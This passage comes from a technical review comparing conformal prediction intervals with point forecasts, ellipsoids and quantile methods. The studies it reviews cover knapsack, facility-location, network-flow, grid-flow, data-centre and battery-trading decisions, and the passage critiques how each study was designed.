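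A simple weighted average of similar past days found a plan most often, although it was not the most accurate forecaster and its plans cost more. A method can find a plan only if the target is achievable at the demand it forecasts, which probably favours forecasters that predict low demand.

### A problem where protection adds nothing

In the knapsack problem mentioned earlier, the planner spends a limited budget on 20 items of uncertain value. Zhao and colleagues simulated 9,000 cases and kept 1,000 of them for testing. The table shows the results at a 90% target.

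| Method | Average value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 1,311.2 | Not applicable |
| Conformal budget set | 1,310.8 | 89% |
| Conformal box | 1,308.7 | 89% |
| Conformal ellipsoid | 1,292.9 | 89% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1,051.1 | 85% |
| Historical ellipsoid | 0 | 89% |

The point forecast was marginally the best. This is expected because the total value is linear in the unknown item values, so good forecasts of their averages are enough, as they were for the driver choosing the shortest route. An uncertainty set can therefore match the point forecast on average value but cannot beat it by much.

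The optimization selected no items when it used the historical ellipsoid, even though the ellipsoid's coverage was as good as that of the conformal sets. Zhao and colleagues had calibrated its size on held-out data too, so the failure comes from centring it on the overall average instead of the forecast. The ellipsoid was also a weak baseline because it included negative item values, which are impossible in the simulation and made every purchase look as if it might lose money. Cutting the set off at zero would have made the comparison fairer without reducing coverage.

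The average of 1,051 for nearest neighbours makes the method look better than it is, because it apparently includes only the 5.4% of cases in which the method found a usable solution at this target.

Protection did help, but only slightly, when Zhao and colleagues changed the test data to hurt the forecast. They cut the actual values of the items with the highest forecasts by up to 70%, with larger cuts where the forecast was less certain. These were the items that someone following the forecast would buy. At a 90% target, the conformal ellipsoid then gave 1.3% more value than the point forecast, while the budget set matched the point forecast.

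### Better forecasts and the same coverage

In a simulated facility-location problem from the same study, only the forecaster varies. The planner chooses which of ten warehouses to open and how to serve 30 districts over five periods with uncertain demand. The study conformally calibrated six forecasters, ranging from ordinary linear regression to a neural network, to a 90% coverage target. Coverage was between 89.5% and 91.5% for all of them, but the average worst-case cost ranged from 42,355 to 49,515, a difference of 17%.

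The most expensive forecaster covered 91.5% of outcomes and the cheapest covered 90.1%, so a planner who switched to the cheapest would have lost 1.4 points of coverage and still met the target. However, the forecaster with the smallest squared error did not give the lowest worst-case cost, which is a reason to compare forecasters on the decisions they lead to, using data kept apart from the calibration set.

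### Changing only the calibration

The earliest direct comparison, by Johnstone and Cox in 2021, comes close to isolating the effect of calibration. A planner divides one unit of activity among two or ten options with uncertain costs. The problem has no inputs and so no forecast, and both uncertainty sets are ellipsoids centred on past averages. One gets its size from a formula for normally distributed data and the other from conformal calibration. The test also includes a planner that ignores uncertainty.

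Johnstone and Cox simulated normal and heavier-tailed costs, records of 100 to 2,500 past cases, and coverage targets from 50% to 95%. They ran each combination 100 times and measured a high quantile of the cost on new cases, such as the 90% quantile for a 90% set. The conformal ellipsoids came closer to the target coverage but did not reduce the costs.

Better coverage may not improve this decision. By the earlier formula for an ellipsoid of size *q*, the worst cost of a split is its average cost plus *q* times its standard deviation. If all the costs have the same average, the best split is the one with the smallest standard deviation, for every *q* above zero. Conformal calibration then changes the worst cost that the planner reports but not the decision. When the averages differ, the size of the set affects the decision, because a larger *q* makes the planner give more weight to reducing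 the spread.

More puzzlingly, the planner who ignored uncertainty did better than both robust planners when the costs were independent. Splitting activity equally between two independent costs with the same distribution gives a standard deviation 29% lower than putting it all on one, so spreading the activity should reduce the high quantiles. Johnstone and Cox leave the discrepancy for further study. Until someone explains it, the simulation is weak evidence about whether robust planning helps, though it can still be used to compare the two ellipsoids.

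A master's thesis supervised by Cox at the same institution, the Air Force Institute of Technology, reached a similar result. In *Evaluating the Performance of Conformal Prediction Generated Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, Johnson (2025) studied minimum-cost flow, the problem of sending goods through a network as cheaply as possible, when the cost of each link is uncertain. Johnson compared split and full conformal sets with interval-based sets and normal ellipsoids, using several network structures and normal, skewed and two-peaked errors. The conformal sets performed comparably to the traditional ones, with slight variations in solution quality.

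Conformal sets showed no clearer advantage with skewed or two-peaked errors, even though the normal formula is wrong for them. The size of the set affects the decision only if it changes which route is best. If one route is clearly the cheapest, two sets of different sizes will usually lead to the same choice.

### Ten intervals for one power cable

The Norwegian grid operator Statnett published a comparison in 2026 that includes plain quantiles of held-out errors, an alternative missing from most studies. Statnett has to forecast how much electricity last-minute balancing trades will send through the Skagerrak cables between Norway and Denmark, because it checks its network for overloads some minutes before the market settles those trades.

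Statnett tested ten methods with an 80% target on about 5,600 quarter-hours (58 days). The table's score is the average interval width plus a penalty for misses, so lower scores are better. The last two rows come from additional checks based on the cable's physical limits.

| Interval | Average width (MW) | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of training errors | 146 | 74% | 307 |
| Quantiles of held-out errors | 175 | 80% | 301 |
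| Split conformal | 175 | 80% | 300 |
| Held-out errors from the last 20 steps | 148 | 56% | 413 |
| Conformal, scaled by predicted error | 155 | 78% | 269 |
| Quantile regression | 151 | 80% | 218 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 155 | 81% | 218 |
| Physical limits alone | 304 | 100% | 304 |
| Quantile regression, cut at the limits | 147 | 80% | 214 |

For this forecast, split conformal prediction gave almost the same intervals as held-out errors without the conformal correction, as expected from the rank argument for large samples. Using training errors instead lowered coverage by six points.

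Letting the width respond to conditions brought a much larger improvement. The physical limits on the flow change over time, and when they leave no room for trade in one direction, a constant margin still includes flows that can't occur. The limits alone scored almost as well as the split conformal interval, despite being 74% wider on average, because they narrow at the right times and always contain the actual flow. Quantile regression reduced the score by more than a quarter. Its coverage was already correct, so adding a conformal step only widened the interval by about 2 MW on each side.

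More complicated models did not necessarily do better. Two Bayesian neural networks, which treat the network's weights as uncertain, scored 318 and 308, worse than split conformal prediction. They also made less accurate point forecasts, so their scores reflect where the intervals were centred as well as how wide they were.

Statnett plans to use the intervals to generate scenarios for managing congestion. It expects that using the physical limits alone would make the system too cautious and raise its costs. That is plausible for an interval twice as wide as the best one, but the comparison scores intervals on width and misses and does not measure the cost of the resulting actions, so it can't be used to estimate the increase.

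### Local widths in a data centre

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *A Conformal Prediction-Based Chance-Constrained Programming Approach*, used an actual decision problem to test interval widths that respond to conditions. The operator of a data centre with its own renewable power supply schedules computing jobs, battery charging and electricity purchases. Some jobs, such as training AI models, can wait for a sunny or windy hour, while others need an immediate response. The schedule must meet each hour's power demand with a chosen probability.

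The conformal sets used quantile regression, so their size depended on inputs such as the weather, while the conventional sets did not use those inputs once the forecast was made. The paper's abstract reports that the conformal sets lowered cost by up to 6.65% and carbon-based energy by up to 6.96%, but its introduction gives 6.96% and 5.51% respectively. These figures are for the most favourable case, so a typical saving would be smaller.

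This comparison is mainly about width. Quantile regression without a conformal step can also produce input-dependent widths, and Statnett's results suggest that such intervals might perform just as well. The conformal step would still be a useful safeguard if the quantile model had poor coverage.

### Trading with a battery

A battery operator makes money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling when it is expensive. O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for electricity price forecasting*, compared seven kinds of interval for this purpose. They used Irish prices from 2019 to 2022 in the day-ahead market and in the balancing market, where trading happens close to delivery and prices vary much more.

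Two trading strategies used the intervals. One bought and sold once in each day or eight-hour period, and the other could trade repeatedly within the battery's limits. The table gives the average profit over both strategies for the two better families of forecaster, random forests and boosted trees.

| Interval | Day-ahead profit (€) | Balancing profit (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 19,430 | 10,574 |
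| Quantile regression | 19,131 | 9,873 |
| SPCI | 19,059 | 10,044 |
| EnbPI | 18,869 | 9,725 |
| Quantile regression on several forecasts | 17,403 | 8,736 |
| Quantile regression on conformal forecasts | 17,342 | 9,492 |
| Split conformal | 16,821 | 4,952 |

The combined intervals average the bounds from quantile regression and the two time-series methods described earlier, EnbPI and SPCI. Decisions based on them earned 1.6% more than those based on quantile regression alone in the day-ahead market and 7.1% more in the balancing market. The day-ahead difference is small enough that another few years of prices could easily reverse it. The combined method also took 25 to 45 minutes to train on a desktop computer, compared with less than two minutes for quantile regression.

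Intervals combined by averaging their bounds were the most profitable, but others had more reliable coverage. Averaging gives up the formal coverage guarantee, and with boosted trees the combined intervals covered 78% of prices in both markets, slightly below the 80% target.

Split conformal prediction had the lowest average profit in both markets. In the balancing market, the single-trade strategy lost €1,215 with split conformal intervals and earned between €2,768 and €3,923 with the others. Split conformal's constant margin may not explain this result, because EnbPI also added and subtracted a margin based on past errors and did far better. EnbPI averages many fitted models and doesn't need to set data aside for calibration, so its intervals may have had a better centre. The experiment can't separate the effects of centre, width and calibration because it changes all three together.

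The usual measures of interval quality did not predict these profits well. In the day-ahead market, split conformal intervals had a slightly better combined score for width and misses than quantile regression, averaged over the two forecasters, but earned 12% less. A trader needs to know which hours will be cheap relative to others, whereas the score measures each hour's interval separately.

O'Connor and colleagues compare the profits of several trading strategies, but none of these uses the point forecast alone. The comparison can therefore help a trader choose between intervals, but not decide whether to use one at all. The simulated profits may also be higher than a trader would earn, since O'Connor and colleagues note that the simulations may not account for transaction costs or a shortage of buyers and sellers.

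#### Trading only when every scenario agrees

*Conformal Uncertainty Quantification of Electricity Price Predictions for Risk-Averse Storage Arbitrage* (Alghumayjan, Xu and Yi, 2024) compared an interval with the point forecast by simulating a small battery trading at New York City's real-time prices throughout 2023. The study used conformal PID control to produce intervals with a 95% target, calibrated on two weeks of prices from 2022.

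The trading rule turns the interval into a decision as follows:

1. Draw 100 possible price paths for the next six hours using the interval.
2. Find the most profitable charging plan for each path.
3. Charge only if all 100 plans charge, and discharge only if all 100 discharge. Otherwise do nothing.
4. Trade either the smallest amount in any plan (the cautious version) or the largest (the bold version).

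Alghumayjan and colleagues created artificial forecasts by adding random errors to the true prices. The errors had a standard deviation of $5 per megawatt-hour for the accurate forecast and $40 for the poor one.

| Forecast | Rule | Profit | Spent on electricity | Days with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Best plan | $9,948 | $7,949 | 54 |
| Accurate | Follow the forecast | $8,284 | $12,936 | 148 |
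| Accurate | Interval, cautious | $7,708 | $3,597 | 43 |
| Accurate | Interval, bold | $8,170 | $4,439 | 35 |
| Poor | Follow the forecast | −$9,903 | $41,301 | 320 |
| Poor | Interval, cautious | $3,697 | $1,316 | 86 |
| Poor | Interval, bold | $3,737 | $2,454 | 104 |

With the accurate forecast, using the interval reduced profit by 1% to 7% and removed about three quarters of the losing days. The battery also charged and discharged much less, which should make it last longer. Many operators would accept the lower profit for these benefits. With the poor forecast, using the interval turned a large loss into a moderate profit.

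The second result depends heavily on the artificial errors. Alghumayjan and colleagues added random noise to the prices, so the poor forecast contains many false gaps between cheap and expensive hours. An operator who trusted it spent five times as much on electricity as one with perfect foresight. Any rule that ignored small price gaps would have avoided many of these trades, and leaving the battery idle all year would have saved $9,903. The experiment shows that some protection against noise is valuable, but without a simple threshold rule for comparison, it can't show whether that protection needs to be conformal.

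#### Adjusting caution as prices arrive

Wu, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Energy Storage Arbitrage under Imperfect Predictions*, used a similar battery and the same year of New York prices, but compared a wider range of methods. Their forecaster predicts the future value of stored energy, and the operator compares this with the current price to decide whether to trade. The true value is known only at the end of the year, too late to correct the method during the year, so the controller uses each new price to recalculate the previous value estimate and adjusts its caution according to the difference between the two estimates.

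The alternatives included a rule that treated the forecast as certain and several established ways to limit risk, such as robust optimisation over an ellipsoid and a chance constraint that assumed normally distributed prices. With the better forecaster, the conformal methods performed about as well as the alternatives. With the poor one, they earned about 47% of the profit available with perfect foresight and clearly outperformed every alternative, while the rule that treated the forecast as certain lost money.

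The poor forecaster had an R² of −0.4, meaning its squared errors were 40% larger than if it had always predicted the average. An operator who checked it on recent data would probably replace it. The conformal controller could still be useful if a previously good forecaster deteriorated without warning, but Wu and colleagues tested a forecaster that was poor throughout. The main comparison also tested each rival method at only one level of caution, so a better-tuned rival might have performed closer to the conformal controller.

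### The studies side by side

The table lists the rival in each comparison and the main difference between it and the conformal method.

| Study and decision | Rival | Main difference | Result for the conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, groceries | Historical ellipsoid | Centre | 27.0% lower cost |
| Zhao and colleagues, groceries | Point forecast | Width | 7.7% lower cost, with altered demand |
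| Zhao and colleagues, knapsack | Point forecast | Width | 0.03% less value |
| Johnstone and Cox, dividing activity | Normal ellipsoid | Calibration | About the same cost |
| Johnson, network flow | Interval sets and normal ellipsoids | Shape and calibration | About the same solution quality |
| Statnett, no decision measured | Held-out error quantiles | Calibration | About the same score |
| Yang and colleagues, data centre | Sets that ignore the inputs | Width | Up to 6.65% or 6.96% lower cost |
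| O'Connor and colleagues, battery | Quantile regression | Centre, width and calibration | 12% to 50% less profit for split conformal, 2% to 7% more for combined intervals |
| Alghumayjan and colleagues, battery | Point forecast | Width | 1% to 7% less profit with an accurate forecast, about $13,600 more with a poor one |
| Wu and colleagues, battery | Several risk rules | How caution adjusts | About the same with the better forecast, clearly more profit with the poor one |

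Few of these studies compare conformal intervals with plain quantiles of held-out errors around the same forecast. The Statnett study does, but it doesn't measure the effect on a decision. This comparison matters most to a planner who already records forecast errors in a spreadsheet, because switching to conformal prediction would change only the rank of the error that sets the margin. The largest published savings come from comparisons with sets that don't use the forecast, such as the historical ellipsoid. Those savings are good evidence for using a forecast, which the planner may already be doing.

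Short test periods are another common weakness. The grocery test covers a single week and Statnett's covers 58 days, so neither covers every season. Having many test cases from the same week doesn't make up for this. If the cost savings of any two grocery cases have a correlation of 0.1, the 500 cases are only about as informative as ten independent ones. The two battery studies cover a full year, but both use 2023 in New York City, so an unusual run of prices that year would affect both.
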